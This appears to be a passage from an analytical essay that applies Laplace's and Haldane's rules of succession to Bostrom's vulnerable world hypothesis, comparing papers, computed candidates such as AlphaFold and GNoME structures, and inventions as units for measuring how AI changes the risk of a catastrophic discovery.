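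The repair is to set aside some probability for the possibility that there are no exceptions. Nuño Sempere suggested this for the urn in a comment on Harling's post, and the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane had worked out the general case in 1932. Give a probability of one half to "there is no black ball", and spread the other half uniformly over θ. An urn without black balls is certain to produce *n* harmless draws, while the other kind does so with probability 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* harmless draws, the chance that the urn contains black balls has fallen from 1/2 to 1/(*n* + 2). Multiplying by the earlier formula gives the chance of a black ball in the next *m* draws:

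*m*/((*n* + 2)(*n* + *m* + 1))

With *n* = 250 and *m* = 100, this probability is about 0.11 percent, compared with 28 percent before. A tenfold AI multiplier raises it to 0.32 percent. Priors smaller than one half also produce a large drop. If "no black ball" has a prior probability of 10 percent, the result is 1 percent, and if its prior is only 1 percent, the result is 8 percent.

There is reason to doubt these low figures. On the half-and-half prior, 250 years without a black ball leave a probability of only 0.4 percent that the urn contains any. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it contains none.

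The new formula's answer also depends on the unit used for a draw, even when nothing about the world has changed. Suppose each year counts as 1,000 draws, so that a draw lasts just under nine hours. Then *n* is 250,000, *m* is 100,000, and the chance of a black ball in the next century is about 0.00011 percent, roughly a thousand times smaller than before. Applying the formula to Harling's other counts gives about 1 in a million for years since agriculture, 1 in 4 million for billions of dollars and 1 in a trillion for person-years. Counting output in single dollars instead of billions would make the 1 in 4 million estimate another billion times smaller.

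Wagenmakers and colleagues note that the chance that the next trial is an exception shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under Laplace's rule and 1/*n*^2 under Haldane's. Under Haldane's rule, a unit 1,000 times finer gives the coming century 1,000 times as many draws, each a million times less likely to be black, so the century's chance of a black ball falls by a factor of about 1,000.

### Uniform in one unit, lopsided in another

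The two calculations give different results because their priors express different beliefs, although both look uniform. A uniform prior over the chance of a black ball per year has an average of one half, so it implies an even chance of drawing one in the first year. A uniform prior over the chance per nine-hour period implies an even chance of drawing one in the first nine hours. In yearly terms, the second prior means being 99.9 percent sure that, if the urn has any black balls, drawing one within a year is more likely than not. Someone who believed that would treat 250 years without a black ball as overwhelming evidence that the urn has none.

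Sevilla and Erdil trace the disagreement between their two seismologists to the same cause. Before looking at any data, the seismologist who counts in decades gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while the one who counts in years gives it 1/11.

We can convert a prior from one unit to another without changing the belief behind it. Suppose *q*, the chance that a year passes without a black ball, has a uniform prior. If the year consists of *k* equally risky smaller draws, and *p* is the chance that one of them is harmless, then *q* = *p*^*k*. The probability that *p* is below some value *x* is the probability that *q* is below *x*^*k*, which is *x*^*k*. So the prior on *p* is not uniform. With *k* = 1,000, nearly all of its probability lies close to 1, and the average chance that a nine-hour draw is black is 1 in 1,001, instead of the 1 in 2 that a uniform prior on *p* would give.

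The rest of the calculation then goes through as before:

1. If the urn has black balls, the chance that *N* small draws are all harmless is now *k*/(*k* + *N*).
2. A record of *n* years contains *N* = *kn* small draws, so this chance is 1/(*n* + 1), exactly as it was in years.
3. The chance that the urn has black balls, after such a record, is again 1/(*n* + 2).
4. The chance of a black ball in the next *m* years is again *m*/((*n* + 2)(*n* + *m* + 1)), or 0.11 percent.

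The discrepancy disappears. Statisticians call the converted prior a beta(*k*, 1) distribution, and Wagenmakers and colleagues' version of Haldane's rule for this family of priors gives the same result.

However, we cannot use the conversion to decide which unit should have the uniform prior. Sevilla and Erdil make this criticism of a similar method by Jonas Moss, which starts from whatever unit seems natural. For the urn, the choice of unit changes the result greatly. With half the prior on the urn having no black ball, and 250 years without drawing one, the chance of a black ball in the next century is about 5 percent if the prior is uniform over the chance per century, 1 percent if it is uniform per decade, 0.11 percent if per year, and 0.0003 percent if per day. None of these is obviously the natural period for inventing something that destroys civilization.

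The conversion also works only if each large draw contains a fixed number of small ones. A year always contains twelve months, but the number of papers per invention can change, and so can the output per year. When the ratio has changed, two people who convert their priors correctly can still disagree about the next century if one assumes a constant hazard per paper and the other assumes a constant hazard per invention.

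### The principle of indifference

The uniform prior rests on the principle of indifference, by which people treat possibilities as equally probable when they know no reason to favor one over another. Zabell calls it the "Achilles's heel" of the rule of succession. The logician George Boole and the philosopher Johannes von Kries both attacked the principle in the nineteenth century, and critics accumulated paradoxes against it. In many of these, splitting one possibility into several, such as a decade into ten years, changes the probability the principle gives for the same thing. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

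Even with the unit fixed, there is more than one way to choose an indifferent prior. *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* notes that a uniform prior over a probability gives special status to probability as a way of describing the problem, when one could equally well use the odds or the logarithm of the odds. The choice matters a lot for black balls, because a uniform prior over θ gives a total probability of only 0.1 percent to shares below 1 in 1,000, where most people who worry about black balls would probably expect the answer to lie.

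One prior treats every size of unit alike. It gives equal weight to each tenfold range of the rate, so one event per 10 to 100 years is as likely as one per 100 to 1,000 years, and switching from years to months changes nothing. Sevilla and Erdil recommend it for events that have already occurred. It fails when none are on record, because it puts so much weight on rates near zero that the formula makes the event certain never to happen. They call this result absurd and avoid it by adding one imaginary event, which gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*), almost the same as Harling's formula.

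That rule is reasonable for earthquakes, because we know that earthquakes happen. One of the paper's two justifications for it explicitly assumes that the event will eventually occur. For the urn, that would mean assuming that a black ball exists. The paper also warns against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the period to be forecast. Harling's output figure comes close to this, with nearly ten times as many draws to forecast as there are on record.

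Zabell concludes that possibilities are equally probable when somebody judges them to be so. A prior then needs reasons, like any other judgement. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* takes a similar, practical approach. It points out that Laplace's rule would have given an even chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first full year when two countries had the bomb, and that anybody could have known this was too high. The remedy is to choose a sensible chance for the first trial, using any comparable cases, and to state the unit with it. A 1 in 50 chance in the first year becomes about 1 in 600 in the first month.

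This is equivalent to adding *M* imaginary harmless draws to the record, and the chance of a black ball in the next *m* draws becomes *m*/(*n* + *M* + *m* + 1). If the chance in the first year after 1750 was 1 in 1,000, then *M* is 998, and the chance for the next century is 7.4 percent. Counting in months, with a first-month chance of 1 in 12,000, gives the same figure. If the first-year chance was 1 in 100, the result is 22 percent, and if it was 1 in 10,000, about 1 percent. The record changes these results little, at least for the smaller starting values. A known hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year would give 9.5 percent over a century, so 250 years without a black ball have only lowered the figure to 7.4 percent.

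### What the record rules out

We can also use the record to exclude some hazard rates without choosing a prior. If the hazard had been 1.2 percent a year since 1750, the chance of reaching the present without a black ball would have been only about 5 percent. Statisticians often doubt a hypothesis that makes the evidence that unlikely, so 1.2 percent a year is a rough upper limit.

At that limit, the chance of a black ball in the next century is 70 percent if we count draws in calendar years and 99 percent if we count them in person-years. If we count them in output, the chance is so close to 100 percent that the record excludes practically nothing. With 10,000 years of draws behind us instead of 250, the limit in calendar years would be 3 percent. These limits depend on the kind of unit, but not on its size or on anyone's prior.

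The record is almost useless for distinguishing a very low hazard from none. If the hazard were 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of no black ball in 250 years would be 99.75 percent, compared with 100 percent for an urn with no black balls. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes the vulnerable world hypothesis as undecidable by statistics until somebody draws a black ball or the urn is empty. That is right about whether a black ball exists, but a long enough record can still show that black balls are rare.

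### Nobody left to count

Sempere raised a second objection in the comments on Harling's post. If the true chance of extinction were 10 percent a year, a species would have about 4 chances in a trillion of lasting 250 years. Any species that did last that long would have a clean record, and by Laplace's rule it would estimate its risk for the coming year at 1 in 252. Nobody can observe a record that contains their own extinction, so perhaps a clean record is no evidence of safety.

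Harling replied that Bostrom's black balls need not cause extinction. The vulnerable world hypothesis requires only devastation, and an event barely severe enough to qualify would leave billions of people alive who would know that it had happened. If such balls were common, we should expect to find one in the record, so its absence is ordinary evidence that they are not common.

This reply works for black balls that leave plenty of survivors but not for those that kill everyone, so the record may be a better guide to devastation than to extinction. Harling also mentions, from memory, an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that survival is evidence even about extinction, because if the risk had been very high, few worlds would still have people in them and it would be surprising to find ourselves in one. Whether that answers Sempere depends on how observers should reason about their own existence,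 a dispute that counting draws cannot settle.

Historians can also look at civilizations other than their own. Bostrom finds no human civilization destroyed by its own inventions, but he does find some that fell to inventions made elsewhere. He suggests that European ships and weapons could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. He leaves such cases out because his definition concerns the civilization that does the inventing. Counting the conquest of the Americas as one black ball in 10,000 years of draws would double Harling's lowest figure from 1 percent to 2 percent.

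## Counting papers and computed candidates

Papers are the easiest of the four units to count. Each has a date, named authors and a database entry, and there are enough of them to show trends. According to *Discovery* (2026), a report by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the world published 3,525,866 science and engineering papers in 2024, or about 9,600 a day. That was up from 2,193,498 in 2014, an increase of about 4.9 percent a year. If the hazard per paper stayed fixed, the hazard per year rose by 61 percent over that decade, most of which passed before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

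These totals cover journal articles and conference papers, and they depend on what the statisticians leave out. NCSES's *Technical Appendix* reports that its filters removed about 13 percent of India's articles and 7 percent of China's between 2008 and 2023, and 21 percent of all articles in materials science. A filter that removed the same share each year would not affect the growth rate. But NCSES also cites a report that the output of paper mills, which produce fraudulent articles and sell authorship, doubles every year and a half, a pace that would increase it about a hundredfold in a decade.

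### Split papers, empty papers and secrets

A team that divides one study into four articles adds three papers to the count without adding any knowledge. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, complained of such "salami papers" in October 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. With a fixed hazard per paper, splitting the study quadruples the team's calculated contribution to the risk. Splitting can also hide a danger. If a lethal recipe is spread over four articles, none of which is enough by itself, a count of papers shows four harmless draws, although anyone who reads all four has the black ball.

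Many papers report nothing new. Some, like those from paper mills, are worthless, but others repeat an experiment to check its result. The American laboratories that confirmed fission in January 1939 added little to Frisch's result, but they made a surprising claim reliable enough for other physicists to build on. It would be odd to call each confirmation a new draw, even though the confirmations probably affected how soon anybody built a bomb.

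Counting papers misses discoveries that are kept secret. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, found that the number of articles in the American Physical Society's journals fell fivefold during the Second World War. If every paper carried the same hazard, wartime physics would have been five times safer than prewar physics, even though those were the years of the Manhattan Project. In peacetime, too, a company that finds something valuable often has good reason not to publish it. Businesses carried out 77 percent of American research and development in 2024 and universities 11 percent, according to NCSES, which warns that paper counts are easy to misread because countries divide research differently between companies, government and universities.

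### Papers multiply faster than ideas

Even if every discovery led to exactly one honest paper, the number of papers might be a poor guide to the number of new ideas. Milojević tested this with the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, some of them from the nineteenth century. The method has three steps:

1. Cut each title into phrases of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", and drop general words like "study" and "effect".
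2. Take a batch of titles from one period that contains 10,000 phrases in total, which is roughly 3,000 articles.
3. Count how many different phrases the batch contains. This number is the "cognitive extent" of the field at that time.

Every batch is the same size, so a field does not score higher just by publishing more. The number of papers rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while cognitive extent grew only by a factor of a few. Physics kept its full breadth of topics when publishing collapsed during wartime, and its breadth grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers was not growing.

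This is good evidence that papers and breadth are different things. It is weaker evidence about the number of discoveries, because breadth at one moment doesn't measure the flow of new ideas over time. A field could replace all its topics every ten years and keep the same cognitive extent, because each batch of papers would be as varied as the last.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, measured something closer to that flow. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to give each paper a disruption score. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it drew on, which suggests that it replaced that work. They then measured how the share of a field's new papers in the top 5 percent for disruption varies with the number of papers the field publishes that year. Multiplying the shares by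 the field sizes gives the last column below.

| Papers in the field that year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field that publishes 100 times as many papers thus gets about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. The return also shrinks as the field grows. Going from 10,000 papers to 100,000 yields only two-thirds more highly disruptive papers. If AI caused that growth, the AI multiplier would be 10 for papers and about 1.7 for highly disruptive papers.

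Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too much to read judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, so they overlook unfamiliar ideas. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field. The data cannot rule out other causes. Fields tend to age as they grow, for example, although the effect of size remained after Chu and Evans controlled for time.

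Both explanations are about attention. If a crowded field produces as many original ideas per paper as a small one, it draws as many balls from the urn per paper, even if researchers ignore most of those ideas. A dangerous result that nobody cites is less likely to be used than a famous one, but it would take only one determined reader to use it. The disruption figures are therefore better evidence of how fast science changes direction than of how many dangerous things it has discovered.

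### One scientist's output and the world's

AI use is clearly associated with more papers per scientist. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites, and used the differences to identify later abstracts that a model had probably helped write. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such abstract onwards. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted, adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on the social science server SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89.3 percent, probably because the models save the most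 time for people writing in a second language.

Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models caused the increase. Someone may start using a model because they already have several papers to finish. The additional papers may also be weaker on average. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers written without AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers.

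*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much wider gap. In 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. This compares different people, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues followed the same authors before and after adoption, so some of the gap probably reflects who takes up AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the AI in their data is older machine learning, such as image classifiers.

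Neither result measures how much AI increases the world's total output of papers. If half of all authors adopted language models and each wrote 36 percent more, total output would rise by 18 percent. Shared authorship can widen the gap between the increase per author and the increase in the total. If five scientists who each write one paper a year all sign each other's work, each now has five publications a year, but the total is still five. In the data of Hao and colleagues, only 0.75 percent of papers used AI, so removing them would hardly change the total.

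The world total of papers shows no jump up to 2024. The yearly figures in NCSES give growth of 5.0 percent a year between 2014 and 2022 and 4.3 percent a year between 2022 and 2024. But journals take a long time to publish, so many papers published in 2023 were finished before their authors had heard of ChatGPT.

Preprints have since risen steeply. arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. At the 2016–2024 growth rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, so the actual count was about 1.6 times the trend. Boboris, writing for arXiv, says that AI tools are helping to drive the rise. 闻乐 reports that submissions in arXiv's category for AI research grew more than sixfold in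 those two years while the other categories roughly doubled, so some of the excess is papers about AI rather than papers that AI made easier to write. In October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month but still received 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

An AI multiplier of around 1.6 in arXiv papers is therefore a fair rough guess for late 2026. It may be too low for the coming years, because Kusumegi and colleagues' data predate reasoning models, and they expect later effects to be much larger than the ones they measured.

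### Whether topics are narrowing

More papers need not mean more topics. Hao and colleagues are widely cited for finding that AI shrinks the range of topics in science by 4.63 percent. They used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each field, they drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not, found the center of each group, and measured the distance from the center to the farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical AI group was 4.63 percent narrower than the non-AI group.

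Hao and colleagues' 4.63 percent figure compares two samples of equal size, so it does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than before. Adding a tight cluster of papers to a field cannot remove any topic already there. The total shrinks only if scientists abandon other subjects to join the cluster, which the figure does not measure. Hao and colleagues worry that this is happening because AI research gathers where data are plentiful, and because two papers that build on the same AI paper are 22 percent less likely to cite each other, a sign that people are working on the same problems in parallel.

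Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked at whole fields instead. Using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, they measured how much vocabulary overlapped between randomly chosen pairs of papers from each year. In physics and mathematics the average overlap hardly changed. Computer science became more uniform, but the trend began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Medicine and biology seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of that narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and author contributions. They did find that the number of papers in computer science and physics grew faster after 2022.

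There is also some evidence that papers using AI are more original than others. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored over a million publications for creativity, defined as novelty combined with later citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. When scientists applied existing AI tools, the gain came mostly from unusual combinations of known ideas. Papers that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new terms. This is compatible with the result of Hao and colleagues, since papers can crowd into a few data-rich subjects and still combine ideas there in new ways.

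These studies suggest that AI has so far increased the number of papers more than the number of topics. If black balls come from new topics, most of the additional papers carry little risk, and the risk per paper has fallen. The additional papers add more risk if black balls come from thorough work on known topics, and how much they add depends heavily on which topics they concentrate on.

### Two hundred million proteins

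A candidate is a molecule, structure or design that a computer has proposed or predicted but nobody has yet made or tested. Computers can produce candidates much faster than people can write papers about them. Counting candidates as draws gives by far the largest AI multipliers.

AlphaFold, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It learned from structures that laboratories had already determined, and Hao and colleagues note that it avoids much of the expense and labor of the usual methods. In July 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute enlarged their public database of predictions from about 1 million structures to more than 200 million. Experimenters had determined roughly 200,000 structures in the preceding half-century.

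Counting each structure as a draw gives an implausibly high estimate of the risk from that release. Nearly all the proteins in the database already exist in living things, and learning a protein's shape does not bring it into the world. A shape may help someone design a drug or a poison, but that takes further work, which the database only makes easier. The release contained about a thousand times as many structures as the field had determined by experiment in its whole history. If those earlier structures had together carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a black ball, then at the same hazard per structure the release would have carried a chance of nearly 10 percent.

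One could instead count AlphaFold itself as one draw, rather than 200 million, and treat each prediction as a use of a ball already drawn. No other choice of unit in this subject changes the count as much, and the smaller count is surely closer to the truth.

### The GNoME crystals

GNoME, another DeepMind system, proposes crystals that may never have existed, whereas the proteins in AlphaFold's database are real. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million new crystal structures that their calculations found to be stable compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 of these remained stable when also compared with the other new structures. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals, so GNoME had apparently multiplied the number by nine. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted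 structures, or about 1 for every 500 on the shorter list. This ratio is not a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri went through the list in a 2024 commentary and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials. Others contained radioactive elements so scarce that nobody could use the material. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method had promise but needed more knowledge of how chemists make crystals.

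Calculated stability is only a first test. A stable crystal may still be impossible to make by any known route, and one that chemists do make may have no interesting properties. So the AI multiplier could be nine for predicted stable crystals and close to one for useful materials. Chemists may still find something valuable in the list later. But a harmful material would also have to go from prediction to synthesis to use, and we can't tell from the number of candidates how many will get that far.

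### More molecules, fewer drugs for the money

Drug companies have tried multiplying candidates for decades, at great expense. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, describes the outcome. Chemists learned to make large families of related molecules at once, which increased the number one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Automated screening cut the cost of testing a molecule against a protein about tenfold. Yet the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 onwards, a fall of around 80-fold. Scannell and colleagues called this Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law of ever cheaper computing.

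*When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), by Scannell and Jim Bosley, explains why cheap molecules might not have made drugs cheaper to discover. They should have done so if a shortage of molecules had been holding the industry back. Developers choose which drugs to try in patients by testing candidates on stand-ins for the human disease, such as cell cultures or mice. The predictive validity of a stand-in is the correlation between how candidates score on it and how well they work in people. Scannell and Bosley found that when successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

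As a simplification, suppose that candidates' true quality and their test scores both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them, and that the developer picks the candidate with the highest score. That candidate's expected true quality is ρ times its expected score. The highest score rises very slowly as the number of candidates grows, because extreme values on a bell curve are rare. The table gives the chosen candidate's expected quality, in standard deviations above average.

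| Candidates tested | Quality if ρ = 0.5 | Quality if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising the test's ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the final choice as much as testing ten times as many candidates at the original ρ. Testing a thousand times as many candidates improves the final choice by only 50%.

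This is strong evidence against a fixed hazard per candidate. When AI multiplies candidates but the tests stay the same, the number of working products rises much less than the number of candidates, so each candidate is less likely to lead to a product. An AI system that predicted more accurately what a molecule does in the body could also lead to many more working products without proposing any more molecules, and a count of candidates would not show that increase.

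But drugs are an imperfect guide to weapons. Scannell and colleagues blamed Eroom's law partly on increasingly cautious regulators and partly on the excellent old drugs that any new one has to beat. Someone who wants to cause harm needs neither regulatory approval nor a product better than those already for sale. The remaining obstacle, shown in the table, is telling the few candidates that work from the many that don't.

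## Counting inventions

An invention is a new method or device that works. This definition excludes most of the crystals GNoME predicted, which nobody has made, and Szilard's 1934 chain-reaction patent, which named no material that would have worked. An invention is also distinct from the paper that reports it and from what people can later do with it.

The polymerase chain reaction, which copies a stretch of DNA millions of times, illustrates the difference. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, thought of it in 1983. The first paper came out at the end of 1985 and the main patent in 1987. Early users had to add fresh enzyme after every round of heating, and the method became routine only after a heat-resistant enzyme and an automatic machine went on sale in the late 1980s. The method appears once in a count of inventions, near the start of this history, many thousands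 of times in a count of papers, and several years later in a count of capabilities.

Inventions are closer than papers to what Bostrom seems to have had in mind when he wrote of reaching into the urn with each act of invention. Counting them also avoids some of the trouble with papers, since splitting a report into four articles adds to the number of papers but not to the number of inventions. But nobody keeps a register of inventions, so people who want to count them use either patents, which are far too many, or historians' lists, which are very short.

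### Three and a half million patents

The world's patent offices received about 3.5 million applications in 2023, nearly half of them in China, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization. The world published roughly as many science and engineering papers in 2024. If every application were an invention, there would be about one invention for every paper.

This is partly because inventors file for the same thing in several countries, and companies surround one product with many patents, as the Manhattan Project did with the calutron. The economist Zvi Griliches described deeper problems in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990). Some inventions do not qualify for a patent, inventors choose not to patent others, and patented inventions differ enormously in value. The number of grants also depends on the patent office. American grants fell sharply in 1979 because the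 office lacked the money to print them. Assuming a fixed hazard per patent would therefore make the estimated risk for 1979 unusually low.

Secrecy distorts the count, and this matters more for black balls than for economics. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it might harm national security, and several thousand such orders are in force. The public record is therefore missing some of the inventions that officials considered dangerous.

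One remedy for unequal value is to pick out the important patents. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues did this in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021) by comparing the wording of each American patent since 1840 with that of patents from the years before and after it. A patent scores high if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and the top-scoring patents count as breakthroughs. The index of breakthroughs rises in the 1880s with electricity and transport, in the 1920s and 1930s with chemicals and electricity, and after 1980 with computers and communications.

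A historian would probably have chosen the same periods, which is some reason to trust the method. But it measures influence on later patents, so a lethal device that nobody imitated would get a low score. It also cannot rank a new patent until later ones exist to compare it with, so nobody will know for years whether the patents of 2026 contain an unusual number of breakthroughs.

### Lists of basic inventions

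Historians and economists have also drawn up lists of basic inventions by hand. Later compilers drew on *The Sources of Invention* (1958), by John Jewkes and colleagues, which contains case histories of the jet engine and penicillin, but also of the zip fastener and the self-winding wristwatch. Another judge might drop the wristwatch, or split the jet engine into several inventions. Compilers also disagree about dates, because some date an invention from its first working model and others from its first commercial sale.

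Economists hoped these lists would settle whether basic inventions come in waves. Followers of Joseph Schumpeter had argued that clusters of basic inventions drive economic upswings lasting decades. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested the idea in *Breaking the Waves* (2003). They combined earlier lists into one series and compared it with a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at some average rate and the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. They tested several definitions of clustering, from regular waves to mere unevenness. The data supported only the weakest, in that the counts varied more than they would in a Poisson process.

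So basic inventions do not arrive at a perfectly steady rate. If each invention carries the same hazard, some years were riskier than others, but nobody could have predicted which, and the unevenness would largely average out over a century.

A short list is of little use for measuring an AI multiplier. Suppose a list gains one basic invention a year on average and arrivals follow a Poisson process. The list would then gain ten or more inventions in five years about 3 percent of the time by chance. If AI doubled the rate, the list would gain ten or more in five years only 54 percent of the time, so a real doubling could easily go unnoticed. Silverberg and Verspagen found that arrivals are more uneven than a Poisson process, which makes chance clusters more common and the test weaker still. Historians would also need time to decide which inventions were basic.

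### One invention, several inventors

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice that Gray was working on one. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus, oxygen and natural selection. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts and knowledge, somebody will make the invention.

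Robert Merton took this further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case and that many apparent exceptions are cases where other people stopped work when they read that somebody had beaten them. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples in detail. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers (people or teams), 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had between five and nine. In total, the 264 discoveries involved 682 acts of discovery.

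Whether to count 264 draws or 682 depends on what the first discoverer does. If Bell publishes, Gray's telephone adds nothing the world would not have had anyway, and a second discovery of a black ball would also add nothing. The first discovery has then already taken the ball out of the urn, so two independent inventions of the same thing count as one draw.

But suppose the first person to find a lethal device keeps quiet, as Szilard wanted to do in Bostrom's thought experiment. Then a second discovery creates another chance that someone will publish or use it. If each discoverer independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 10 percent with one discoverer, 27 percent with three and 65 percent with ten. Counting distinct inventions would miss this increase. Independent discoveries therefore matter most for inventions whose danger is obvious to their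 inventors, since those are the ones a responsible inventor might hide.

Critics of the lists object that a single name often covers several different inventions. Gray and Bell, for instance, were not working on identical instruments. A strict judge could count many of Merton's multiples as separate inventions, while a lenient one could count every device that carries speech along a wire as a single invention. Papers are easier to count because everyone agrees on where one ends and the next begins.

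### A thousand coupons

Duplicate discoveries suggest a way to estimate how many new inventions a larger research effort would produce. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each grasping an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples have no hands on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three and 15 have four. Price noticed that the last three figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 double, 51 triple and 17 quadruple discoveries.

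Mathematicians call this the coupon-collector problem, after the cards that used to come in packets of cigarettes. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017), in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*, apply it to an explorer who learns about the members of a fixed set with the help of some technology. Each step turns up one member at random, whether or not the explorer already knows it. If all *M* members are equally likely to turn up and the technology makes no mistakes, the expected share known after *T* steps is

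1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − 1/*M*)^*T*

where ρ₀ is the share known at the start. With 1,000 possible inventions and none known, 1,000 draws find about 632 of them, and 10,000 draws find all but a small fraction of one. Ten times as many draws thus yield only about 1.6 times as many inventions.

The effect depends on how many draws people would have made without AI:

| Draws without AI | Inventions found | Inventions found with ten times the draws | AI multiplier in inventions |
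|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 95 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 95 | 632 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

When there are few draws, almost every draw finds something new, so the two multipliers are nearly equal. They diverge as the number of draws in the period approaches the number of possible inventions. The ratio of new inventions with AI to new inventions without it doesn't depend on how much people knew at the start, because prior knowledge reduces both numbers by the same proportion.

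Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that one of the 1,000 inventions is black, and that it is as easy to find as the others. The chance of finding it is 0.63 percent with 1,000 draws and 1.0 percent with 10,000, so the risk rises 1.6-fold, as does the expected number of distinct inventions found. Each draw initially has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being black. Applying that figure to all 10,000 draws would give a risk of 9.5 percent, nearly ten times too high, because most of the later draws repeat inventions already known to be harmless.

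This is less reassuring if the black ball is hard to find. If it has a tenth of the usual chance of turning up on each draw, the risk is about 0.1 percent with 1,000 draws and 0.63 percent with 10,000. That is 6.6 times as high, although the number of inventions rises only 1.6-fold. Additional draws add little to the chance of finding easy inventions, which people would have found anyway, but a great deal to the chance of finding obscure ones. Vempaty and colleagues cover this possibility by giving every member of the set a quality as well as a probability of turning up. They write about useful discoveries, but the same algebra applies to lethal ones.

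Merton's figures contain a hint that inventions do differ in how easy they are to find. In Price's orchard, fewer than four apples in a thousand should have five or more hands on them. Merton and Barber had 17 such discoveries, so some apples probably hang lower than others. (They did not choose their cases at random, and famous quarrels over priority are easier to notice, so this is only a hint.)

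The coupon model has two larger weaknesses. It assumes that researchers search blindly, but they read each other's work, and most stop looking for an invention once somebody publishes it. Accidental duplication is then limited to the interval between a discovery and the news of it, so the multiplier of 1.6 is too low for a field that shares its results quickly. The model also assumes a fixed set of things to find. That is reasonable for the chemical elements and minor planets whose discovery curves Vempaty and colleagues set out to explain, but new inventions supply components for others, so the set of possible inventions grows as people draw from it.

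### Two refutations of one hypothesis

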